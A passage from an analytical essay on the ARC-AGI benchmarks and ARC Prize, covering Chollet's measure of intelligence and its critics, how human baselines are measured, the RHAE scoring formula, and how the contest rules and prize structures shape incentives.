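R R . . . B B          . . . R R B B
R . . . . B B          . . . R . B B
. . . . . . .          . . . . . . .
```

Example 2, before      Example 2, after
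. B B .                . B B .
. B B .                . B B .
. . . .                . . R .
. . . .                . R R .
. . R .                . . . .
. R R .                . . . .

Test, before           Test, after
. . . . . . . .        ?
B B . . . . R .
B B . . . R R .
. . . . . . . .
```

We can treat connected squares of one colour as an object. In the first example, the blue object stays still, and the red one keeps its shape but moves three squares to the right. Several rules would explain this. Red might always move three squares right, move right until something blocks it, or move towards blue until they touch.

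In the second example red moves up by two squares, which rules out the first two explanations. The third still fits, because blue is now above red and the two end up touching. In the test grid blue is on the left, so red should move left until it touches blue, which takes three squares:

```
. . . . . . . .
B B . R . . . .
B B R R . . . .
. . . . . . . .
```

Red never moves left in the examples, so a solver that had only memorised their movements would fail. Someone who sees objects that move and touch will probably find the rule quickly, and Spelke finds this kind of knowledge in infants.

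Chollet suggested that a program could work in much the same way. Its developers would write a small programming language for operations such as "move until contact". The program would combine these operations into many candidate rules, keep the ones that reproduce the examples, and apply the three most promising to the test grid.

### Where the theory and the gap definition part

Each puzzle has its own rule, so a machine that fails a puzzle people find easy probably learns less efficiently than they do. This is how the theory supports the gap definition. But the formula gives each system a score that can rise or fall by small amounts, whereas the gap is either closed or not.

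In 2019 Chollet described general intelligence as a spectrum and rejected AGI "in an absolute sense" as a goal. But he allowed that researchers might gradually extend a machine's scope and efficiency until they matched a person's, which is roughly the point where the machine would count as AGI under the gap definition.

The formula also averages across tasks, so the prodigy in the driving example, which learns nearly everything quickly but never learns to drive, would score zero on driving and could still get a high score overall.

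The definition and Chollet's measure of intelligence also differ in how they treat the resources a developer uses, and the kind of resource matters. The veteran in the same example leaves no gap, but Chollet would give it a score close to zero because it needed so much experience for every task.

Suppose another system sees only the three examples that a person sees in a puzzle, then uses a data centre for a year to try out possible rules. It could score as high as a person, because Chollet counts information and deliberately leaves out computing power, time and energy, though he suggests that others could add them. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) relates a system's performance on a weighted list of tasks to the power it uses. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves but not the reasoning between them, so it would also give this system full marks.

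There is a case for leaving computing power out of the definition. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Few people would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. But a machine that needs a data centre for a year to solve one puzzle is not much like a person, and it would be misleading to say that it "learns as efficiently as a human".

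### Quantities that nobody can compute

No program can calculate K for every string, so nobody can work out a system's exact score. The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no program can even approximate K to within a fixed margin of error. He also points out that Chollet proves no theorems with his formula, and finds the exercise unconvincing.

His sharpest criticism is that D depends on the choice of programming language. The length of the shortest program varies with the language, which theorists usually tolerate because switching languages changes every length by at most a constant. But D is a ratio of two lengths, and adding a constant to both can change it greatly. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, D is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and D is almost 1. The same task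 would then be rated as requiring almost no generalisation in the first language and almost the maximum in the second.

A language that wastes a million bits on every program would be a perverse choice, and Gurevich accepts that one could, in principle, fix a sensible language in advance. He doesn't think the problem matters much to Chollet's approach, because he thinks the approach was never really founded on the mathematics, though the mathematics can still serve as inspiration. This seems right, and the Foundation's later work supports it. When its designers checked that two games in ARC-AGI-3 were different enough, they used a rough, practical version of the idea behind K(s | t). They asked whether one program could solve both games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

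Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, raised a different doubt when Gurevich asked him about the theory. He wanted to know what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes. Chollet claimed only that his definition was useful, not that it was the one true definition, but that claim also needs evidence. Chollet predicted that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and admitted that it might fail, as Newell's hopes for chess had.

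### A measure without people

Chollet defends using people as the yardstick, which some critics object to, by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person might do well in many sports, but no human body is suited to the surface of Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a program could follow. Since no mind is good at everything, he argues, researchers have to choose a range of tasks to test, and tasks that matter to people are the only ones they can currently assess meaningfully.

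Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work equally well for people, dogs, flies and robots. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, meaning any situation a computer could simulate in which the agent acts, observes the results and receives rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. The sum covers every such environment. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so simple environments count most.

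The weighting is meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also produces these four numbers but continues with 58, and they regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Because Deep Blue can only play chess, it scores very low on their measure, below a basic program that only records which actions have brought rewards.

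Nothing in this formula refers to people, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. A machine could therefore beat us on universal intelligence while failing tasks that any child can do. Legg and Hutter also say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever method or an impossibly large table of answers. The gap definition, applied literally, doesn't distinguish between the two either, but Chollet would give the table almost no credit.

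Universal intelligence is no easier to compute than Chollet's measure, since it also depends on K. The way it weights environments is also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 or less. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects simplicity as a justification for the weights.

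The most damaging problem is again the choice of language. An environment that takes a long program to describe in one language may take a very short one in another, which changes its weight. Legg and Hutter knew that this could alter the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and reasonably simple languages. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective". Chollet also calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective", but his formula makes the choice explicit as ω.

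## How is "easy for people" measured and scored?

A task counts toward the gap between people and computers only if people find it easy, so ARC Prize needs evidence about people as well as machines. At first it had very little. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people tried the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and solved 97% and 98% of them. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but two testers are too few to tell us much about how easy the general public would find them.

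### Crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1

Researchers at New York University produced better numbers. Their first study, *Fast and flexible* (2021), by Aysja Johnson and colleagues, tested people on 40 of the 400 training puzzles. People solved 83.8% of them on average, and at least one person solved each puzzle. But the training puzzles are easier than the evaluation puzzles, which researchers use to test machines.

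In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) then tested 1,729 people on all 800 public puzzles. They hired participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants received $10 for trying five random puzzles, with up to three attempts at each. About ten people tried each puzzle.

Participants solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles on average. On the evaluation puzzles, they got 47.8% right on the first attempt and 60.2% within two. About a third of people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, while one in six solved none. A quarter of the evaluation group quit early. The evaluation average would have been between about 56%, if they had failed all their remaining puzzles, and about 69%, if they had solved them all.

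Yet 790 of the 800 puzzles had at least one solver. LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, which is what a worker on that website typically does for that pay, from competence, which is what people can do. The average measures performance and might change with better pay or different people, while the 790 solved puzzles are evidence of competence.

The average human score on ARC-AGI-1 is 60.2% with two attempts per puzzle and 64.2% with three. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it published a table that it said allowed two attempts but gave the three-attempt score, overstating the human average by four percentage points.

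### Four hundred people in a conference room

For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation ran its own study. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people came to 90-minute sessions, with up to 34 in the room at once. They received $115 to $150 for taking part and $5 for each task they solved. Together they made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and got 62% right.

The Foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, which is also the number of attempts a machine gets. The first round of selection was slightly looser for the third or so of tasks that had more than one test grid, because a task could pass if two people solved any one of its grids. Two independent testers then completed every task in the evaluation sets.

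The Foundation judged tasks that missed this bar too challenging and excluded them, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's web summary of the study. The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore results from how the Foundation chose the tasks.

The average person did much worse. ARC Prize reported an individual average of 60% at launch. The later paper gives 66% of attempted test grids, or 75% when the Foundation totalled the results by task. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's results and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This is decent evidence that the tasks don't require special training, although it relies on self-reported backgrounds.

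Time is another way to measure how easy a task is, but the published figures conflict. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but the Foundation's own ARC-AGI-2 study found an average of 2.7 minutes. LeGris's workers spent more than six minutes per attempt on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, though some of that time was spent filling in the grid.

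### First-time players in San Francisco

For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation needed people who had never played the games. It decided against basing scores on data from people who played the preview games online in 2025 because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains, somebody could have played anonymously before logging in.

The Foundation instead brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could try each game only once, though they could restart a level. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop. On average, people tried about nine games per session.

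Around ten people tried each game, and the Foundation accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. When a game failed this test, its designer could watch recordings of the players to see where they got stuck, revise the game and try again.

Some of the Foundation's other rules probably raised the measured success rate. An attempt counted only if it contained more than 30 actions, so somebody who gave up after 20 didn't count as a failure. The Foundation also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. The results therefore describe people who tried, which is sensible if the aim is to find out what people can do.

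In April 2026, ARC Prize published the human results for the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of the 342 plays, or 42%. In one game, every player finished, but in 15 games most players failed, and in another four exactly half did. Only two of the 14 people who tried one game finished it, and only two of 12 finished another.

The typical visitor probably did worse on the hidden games that the Foundation uses to score machines. The Foundation made the public games easier on purpose and describes the hidden ones as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI".

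### A panel that scores 100%

The 100% human score that ARC Prize reports is for a panel, which gets credit for a task if any two members solve it. The table compares panels with individuals.

| Test | Panel | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 98.8% (at least one solver in three attempts) | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% (at least two solvers in two attempts) | 60–75%, depending on the method |
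| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% (at least two solvers in one attempt) | 42%, public games only |

A task can pass the Foundation's test even if the typical person fails it. If each of ten people independently has a 30% chance of solving a task, the chance that nobody solves it is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or 12.1%. The chance that at least two people solve it, and that it therefore passes, is about 85%. Even a task that each person has only a 10% chance of solving would pass about 26% of the time.

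The averages in the table are also slightly too high if researchers calculate them from the same test results they used to choose which tasks to keep. In the 30% example, the tasks that pass would have an average success rate of about 34%, because the selection removes tasks whose testers happened to do badly.

A panel of programs also scores higher than its best member. In the first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the private puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one program.

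The best argument for using a panel is that people fail for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as boredom or low pay. If two untrained people finish a game on their first try, people can clearly do it, and a machine that fails it lacks something that some people have. But this doesn't show that the game is easy. If a task counted as easy only when more than half of the people who tried it succeeded, 19 of the 25 public games wouldn't qualify, and a machine could close the gap without solving them.

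### Relative Human Action Efficiency

A machine's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it takes, where an action is a key press or click that affects the game. The Foundation calls this score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) and adapted the idea from a robot navigation measure based on whether a robot reaches its goal and how direct its path is.

For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the machine takes. The level score is

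S = (h / a)²

up to a cap, which limits the credit for beating the baseline. A level that the machine doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The total score is the plain average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels, in which the machine fails the last one.

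| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.03 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 7.03 / 15, or 46.9%. The game score is also capped, so a machine that finishes only the first four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them.

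The Foundation gives later levels more weight because the first level is a tutorial, which a player can sometimes finish by luck. Later levels usually require everything the player has learned. According to *Schema* (2026), the public games have 183 levels in total, or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, the last level is worth 25% of the score and the first less than 4%.

The Foundation scores levels separately so that long ones don't dominate. In one public game, level 6 takes about ten times as many actions as level 1, so adding up actions across the whole game would make the first level almost irrelevant.

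To save money, the Foundation stopped a model on any level once it had used five times as many actions as a person. A finished level therefore scores at least about (1/5)², or 4%. The Foundation often explains the formula with the example of a machine that takes 100 actions on a level where people take 10, and so scores 1%. Under the launch rules for the official leaderboard, that machine would have been stopped after 50 actions and scored zero.

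### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions any tester had needed. The Foundation wanted a strong human result but didn't want one exceptional player to set the standard. On 14 April it changed the baseline to the median and raised the cap on level scores from 1 to 1.15, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records.

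The first change addressed luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice that determined whether they could still finish in the fewest possible actions, with no way of knowing which option was right. The second change helped players who did very well on most levels. Under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100%. Now extra credit from good levels can make up for a bad one.

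Only people who finished a level count toward its median. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so with four finishers the baseline is third place. If only two people finished, the baseline is the slower of them, who is also the second-best player, so the change did not affect the levels people found hardest.

On other levels the change could make a large difference, because the score depends on the square of the baseline. Suppose the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 28. A machine that took 56 would score 12.8% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

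The Foundation has described the new cap in two incompatible ways. The formula in the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio h / a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.3225. The text of the same paper caps the level score itself at 115%, as do ARC Prize's scoring rules. The order of capping and squaring didn't matter when the cap was 1, because 1 squared is still 1, so the Foundation may have just replaced the number in the old formula.

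The difference can change a score by several points. If the machine in the example had finished level 4 in 20 actions instead of 30, its game score would be 50.9% with the level score capped at 1.15, and 55.5% under the formula. The scoring rules are probably the better guide, since they explicitly limit a level's score to "at most 1.15".

The revised paper also changed the launch scores, which is one reason why published figures differ.

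| Model | March 2026 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The 0.26% that ARC Prize announced for "frontier AI" at launch matches GPT-5.4's score. It was neither the best score nor the average.

The new rules can't explain all of these changes. The median baseline is never lower than the second-best one, and a higher cap can't lower a score, so no model should have lost points. GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that the Foundation also reran the models or changed some of the games. ARC Prize estimated that the new rules raised scores by half a percentage point for both people and machines, but no model in the table gained that much.

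### Does the formula exaggerate the gap?

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on an online forum, called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation had adjusted its method until it got the result it wanted. In momom2's view, the formula guarantees people a high score, punishes machines for being even slightly worse than people, and hides it when they are better.

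The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale." The 100% score for people means at least two testers finished each game, whereas the machine's score also depends on which levels it finished and how many actions it took.

The published results are enough to estimate how individual people would score on the machines' scale. Ten people played each of five public games. If they had all matched the baseline on every level they finished, they would have averaged about 67%. Their real average must have been lower, because many of them took more actions than the median. Even 67% is far below 100%, though far above what any model scored at launch.

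The Foundation squares the ratio because a machine that took twice as many actions as a person would otherwise still get 50%. It wanted a clearer difference between the scores of machines that are nearly as efficient as people and those of machines that try things until something works. It caps level scores because a machine might find a bug and finish a 20-action level in two actions. Without a cap, that one level could outweigh the rest of the game.

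Squaring lowered the launch scores but can't have created the gap, which exists mainly because the models rarely finished levels. The five-times limit kept h / a at about 0.2 or higher on every level that a model finished, so squaring can have reduced a level's score by a factor of five at most. Without squaring, Gemini's score would have risen from 0.37% to less than 2%. Even with full marks for every level it finished, regardless of how many actions it took, Gemini would have scored no more than about 9%. However, the limit also stopped some runs that might eventually have succeeded.

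The cap became more important once machines overtook people. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score in September 2026, ARC Prize found that in one set of runs it had used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Because of the cap, the score doesn't reflect that lead. The Foundation also admitted that it had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, so squaring made less difference than expected.

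### GAIA, where the average person does well

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) also uses questions that people find easy, but it measures people differently. Its 466 questions are simple in concept but often tedious to answer. One is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. A harder one requires identifying an astronaut in a NASA photograph, then finding out which member of his astronaut group spent the least time in space. People took about six minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the hardest. Mialon and colleagues argued that AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on such questions.

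People answered 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 answered 15% correctly with plugins that let it browse the web and run code, even though the researchers chose the plugins for each question by hand.

GAIA's human score of 92% comes from the people who checked its questions. Two new annotators answered each question independently, and if they disagreed with its author or with each other, the researchers repaired or removed it. Only 68% of the questions were kept unchanged. The annotators were paid and were probably more careful than most people. Still, 92% is an average for individuals, so it is more reasonable to call GAIA easy for people than the public games in ARC-AGI-3, which players finished 42% of the time.

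Machines have improved greatly since then. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best score of 64.8% on the 165 questions whose answers are public. A year later, the best general-purpose agent on the same leaderboard scored 74.6%, and *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports 76.4% for another system.

These scores are harder to interpret because the answers are public, and an agent with web access can come across them. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) searched its own agent's records for visits to pages known to contain GAIA material. It flagged seven of the runs behind its main score, and the agent had answered correctly in all seven.

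The other 300 questions have secret answers. On the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, a combination of several models entered in June 2026 scored 93.36% on them. The questions have been public since 2023, so developers can tune their systems to them, which they can't do with ARC Prize's hidden games.

That entry beats the 92% average for people but falls short of what people would score by ARC Prize's panel standard. By that standard, people would score close to 100% on GAIA, because the researchers kept a question only if the annotators agreed on the answer or someone could fix the question.

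## How does the ARC Prize turn the definition into rules?

The ARC Prize runs on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming competitions. A team uploads a program, and Kaggle runs it on puzzles or games the team has never seen. ARC Prize lists three goals for the 2026 competition: getting more researchers to explore new ideas, open-sourcing progress towards AGI, and speeding up the discovery of AGI. ARC Prize (2026) presented the contests at their launch as a way to close the gap between people and computers, but finding out whether the gap has closed isn't one of the listed goals.

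The rules require that people can do the tasks and that the tasks are new to the machine. Both requirements follow from the gap definition and the theory behind it. The organisers added the other rules mainly to limit costs, attract outsiders and make the results available to everyone.

### Hidden tasks and two answers

If developers know a puzzle in advance, they can solve it themselves and write the solution into their program. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* calls this "encoding their intelligence into the solution", and ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles secret to prevent it. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 17% of a hidden set that was supposed to be equally hard. ARC Prize suspected that the hidden puzzles were harder, but a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 42% of the public puzzles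 and 43% of the hidden ones, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the 2020 winner's scores.

Teams can learn about hidden puzzles by submitting often. If a team changes only how its program handles one puzzle and the score goes up, it has learned something about a puzzle it has never seen. The private set for ARC-AGI-1 had only 100 puzzles, and by the end of 2024 teams had made roughly 10,000 submissions, according to ARC Prize (2024).

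ARC Prize first reduced the number of submissions a team could make each day. In 2025 it began using the semi-private tasks for the public standings during the contest, so teams now get a score on the private tasks only once, after the contest closes.

A program can submit two answers for each test grid, and it gets credit if either is exactly right. The second answer is useful because the few examples in a task sometimes fit more than one rule. Two answers are too few for a program to succeed by trying every rule it can think of, although a team can use a different method for each answer. ARC-AGI-3 has no such allowance because every action counts, including those used on a wrong guess.

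### No internet, and a small computer

Programs can't use the internet while Kaggle runs them. ARC Prize (2024) explained that this reduces cheating and contamination, which is when a model has already seen the test puzzles. A program that sent a hidden puzzle to a company's server would also reveal it to that company. The rule excludes models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which people outside the companies can only use online. Competitors can still use models they can download and run on Kaggle's machines.

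ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate leaderboard with no prizes. When it introduced this leaderboard in 2024, it allowed entrants to spend up to $10,000 on a run and offered to refund up to $2,500 for a verified new high score.

The gap definition covers what any machine can do, so a commercial model could close the gap without being eligible for prize money. This has already happened on a small scale. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, while the $700,000 grand prize for scoring 100% in the contest remained unclaimed.

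Kaggle also limits how much computing a program can use. In 2024 a program could run for up to 12 hours on a single P100 graphics processor. In 2025 programs had four newer processors, and ARC Prize valued the computing at about $50. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the 2026 limits as 12 hours on four L4 processors for ARC-AGI-2 and nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000 for ARC-AGI-3.

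ARC Prize limits computing mainly because a data centre could solve the puzzles by brute force, whereas AGI is supposed to acquire skills efficiently. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Chollet's own measure counts knowledge and experience but not computing power. The contest limits computing during the test but lets a team train its model beforehand on as many home-made puzzles as it likes. The limits also failed to keep brute force out of the 2020 contest, where the programs that together solved nearly half of the private puzzles all relied on it.

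ARC Prize also gave a practical reason for the limit, saying that computing costs money and "we have to pick a starting line somewhere." A low limit makes it easier for a student to compete with a company. But it rewards skill at making large models fit on small machines, which has little to do with learning new tasks. Frieder's team had to compress a model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

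The time limit is easier to defend for ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring formula doesn't penalise thinking, so only the limit keeps a program from planning each move indefinitely.

One other efficiency rule had no effect. To win the 2025 grand prize, a program had to cost no more than about $2.50 per task, but the hardware limit already restricted programs to $50 of computing for the 240 hidden tasks, or about 21 cents per task.

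### Publishing before seeing the score

Winners must release their own code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it freely. They can include other people's code only if its licence allows public sharing. ARC Prize wanted to counterbalance the secret research at large companies. In 2024 it said that if someone solved ARC-AGI privately, it would keep the prize going until someone else reproduced the work openly. The gap definition doesn't require openness, since a secret machine would close the gap just as well as a public one.

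In 2024 the team with the highest score, MindsAI, didn't publish its method, so the $25,000 first prize went to the runner-up. ARC Prize acknowledged that its incentive to publish was "not quite compatible" with well-funded startups. The following year it began requiring teams to publish before they learned their private scores.

The new rule requires teams to publish their methods before they see their scores, which discourages some teams with valuable methods from entering. Suppose a team could sell its method for $100,000 if the method stayed secret, and has a 10% chance of winning $700,000. If the team sees its score first, it can choose to publish only if it has won, so it loses nothing by entering. If it has to publish first, it gives up $100,000 for a chance worth $70,000 on average, and it will probably stay out. In return, the public gets the methods of teams that enter and lose.

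### Why 85%, and why 100%?

The 85% threshold was based partly on a mistake. When ARC Prize launched in June 2024, it said that 85% was the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles, but nobody had measured that score. Researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles, and *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* describes the result as a rough estimate of human performance that was probably too high. ARC Prize corrected its claim a day later but kept the threshold, which it called "somewhat arbitrary". It had considered thresholds of 95% to 100%, but chose 85% because it was high enough to count the test as solved and low enough to allow for imperfect puzzles.

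A machine that scores 85% does better than the average person on either test. But people have collectively solved all 120 private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, and a machine can fail 18 of them and still reach 85%, so passing doesn't mean the gap is zero.

Luck also matters near the 85% threshold. If we treat the 120 tasks as a random sample, a program that can solve 82% of such tasks would reach 85% a little over one time in five.

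In 2024, ARC Prize called solving ARC-AGI necessary but not sufficient for AGI. ARC Prize (2025) announced that future versions of the test would focus on shrinking the gap between people and computers in basic human abilities "towards zero".

The 100% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to that goal. To reach it, a program has to finish every level of all 55 private games and be about as efficient as the median player who finished them. A single faulty game or unlucky failure would keep it below 100%. A program with an independent 99% chance of success on each game would complete all 55 only 58% of the time. An individual person would almost certainly fall short, since people failed in most of their attempts at even the easier public games.

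### Thresholds and rankings reward different risks

The 2025 competition combined a threshold prize with a ranked contest. It offered $700,000 to anyone who reached the fixed standard of 85%, and $25,000 to whoever came first, however poor their results.

Suppose a team can choose between two methods that year. The safe one will score 30%, which should be enough for first place. The risky one has a 5% chance of scoring 90% and will otherwise score almost nothing. No other team will reach the threshold.

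| Method (invented numbers) | Average winnings from rank | Average winnings from threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Bold | $1,250 | $35,000 | $36,250 |

The ranked prize favours the safe method, but adding the threshold prize makes the bold method pay better on average if its chance of success is above about 3.4%. A team that needs the money might still choose the safe method.

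The two kinds of prize also affect how hard teams work. A team stuck at 30% gains nothing from the threshold prize by reaching 35%, but it may move up several places in the ranking. Once a team has passed the threshold, only the ranking gives it a reason to improve.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 9,661 software contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011) and found that adding competitors can make each one try less hard, because each has a smaller chance of winning. But extra competitors also made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution, and when nobody knew which approach would work, this benefit outweighed the loss of effort. Nobody knew which approach would solve ARC-AGI in 2024, so it made sense to recruit widely. ARC Prize (2024) set aside $75,000 for events, including a tour of American universities.

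Teams' incentive to keep their methods secret depends on how the organisers divide the money. In a ranked contest, or one that rewards the first team to pass a threshold, a team that shares its method may help a rival beat it. But in 2024 and 2025, up to five teams that passed 85% would have shared the grand prize, so a winner would have lost only part of the money if a rival also succeeded.

Halac, Kartik and Liu analysed this choice mathematically in *Contests for Experimentation* (2017), for contests where nobody knows whether the goal is achievable. If organisers announce every success immediately, competitors who hear nothing for a long time infer that everyone else is failing, and may give up. Under some conditions, organisers get more innovation by keeping successes secret until the end and splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeds. ARC Prize's old grand prize had the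 same sharing rule, but its public leaderboard let every team see how far the others were from 85%.

### How ARC Prize divides the money

| Contest | For passing a threshold | For rank | For papers and write-ups | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $600,000 at 85% | $50,000 | $75,000 | – |
| 2025 | $700,000 at 85% | $50,000 | $75,000 | $175,000 held back for later prizes |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 (June rules) | $150,000 at 85% | $275,000 | $275,000 | – |
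| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | $700,000 at 100% | $75,000 | – | $75,000 for milestones |
| 2026, papers on either test | – | – | $450,000 | – |

A threshold prize costs the organisers nothing until somebody wins it. In 2025 ARC Prize advertised $1 million in prizes, but nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. The awards it lists for that year, for scores and papers, total $137,500. The unclaimed grand prize rolls over to the next year.

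Some of the ARC-AGI-3 prize money goes to teams that publish their code early. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* sets two milestones, at the end of June and the end of September. At each one, the top three teams that have released their code receive $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500. ARC Prize says it created these awards to encourage new ideas and further work on them. When it announced the June winners, it invited other competitors to copy the winning programs and improve them.

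Even the leading team can gain by publishing its method early. First place at the end of the contest pays $40,000 and second place pays $15,000. Suppose sharing its method lowers a team's chance of first place from 60% to 30%, and the team comes second whenever it doesn't win. Sharing then loses it $7,500 on average, much less than the $25,000 milestone award. The calculation would be different for a team that expected to win the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa Labs, which won the June milestone, also finished first in December.

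The paper awards are for ideas that may not produce a high score yet. They resemble Shieber's proposal, made in response to the Loebner Prize, that experts should reward promising research. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* lists six criteria, each of which judges score from 0 to 5:

- accuracy, based on the program's leaderboard score
- universality, meaning whether the method would work on other problems
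- progress, meaning how much the paper raises anyone's chance of reaching 85%
- theory, meaning how well the paper explains why the method works
- completeness
- novelty

A paper doesn't need a high-scoring program to be eligible. But most of the 2026 paper prize money, $375,000, is reserved for papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 5. Even with full marks on everything else, a paper needs more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy to qualify. A paper with an original idea that doesn't work yet can therefore win one of the three ranked awards, worth $75,000 in total, but probably nothing from the larger pool.

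### The 2026 change to the ARC-AGI-2 contest

In the week before the 2026 contest opened, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered most of the $700,000 in prize money to the team with the highest score. This version may have been a draft. By June, ARC Prize had divided the same amount very differently.

| Reward | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| First place by score | $425,000 | $75,000 |
| Lower places by score | $75,000 (four teams) | $200,000 (seven teams) |
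| Passing 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Best written-up solution | – | $275,000 |

Under the March rules, the "grand prize" was the award for first place, because ARC Prize planned to retire ARC-AGI-2 from its official competitions after 2026. First place paid $375,000 more than second. The test had only 120 puzzles, so a single puzzle solved by luck could have decided who got the extra money. The June rules reduced the difference to $25,000 and gave more to teams further down, raising fourth place from $5,000 to $35,000. This gave a team in the lead less reason to spend its last weeks trying to solve one more puzzle.

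The June rules also used the name "grand prize" for a separate award, which judges would give to the write-up with the best average across six criteria, each scored from 0 to 5. These are probably the same six criteria as for the paper awards. If so, accuracy makes up only a sixth of the result. A team that scored 5 for accuracy and 3 for everything else would average 3.33 and lose to a team that scored 2 for accuracy and 4 for everything else, which would average 3.67.

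A team that came first and was the first to pass 85%, but wrote a poor explanation, could have won $625,000 under the March rules and only $225,000 under the June rules. The March rules didn't depend entirely on scores either, because ARC Prize made the $425,000 conditional on an interview and on the "solution type", without saying which types it would accept. The June criteria were more explicit but still left the judges a lot of freedom.

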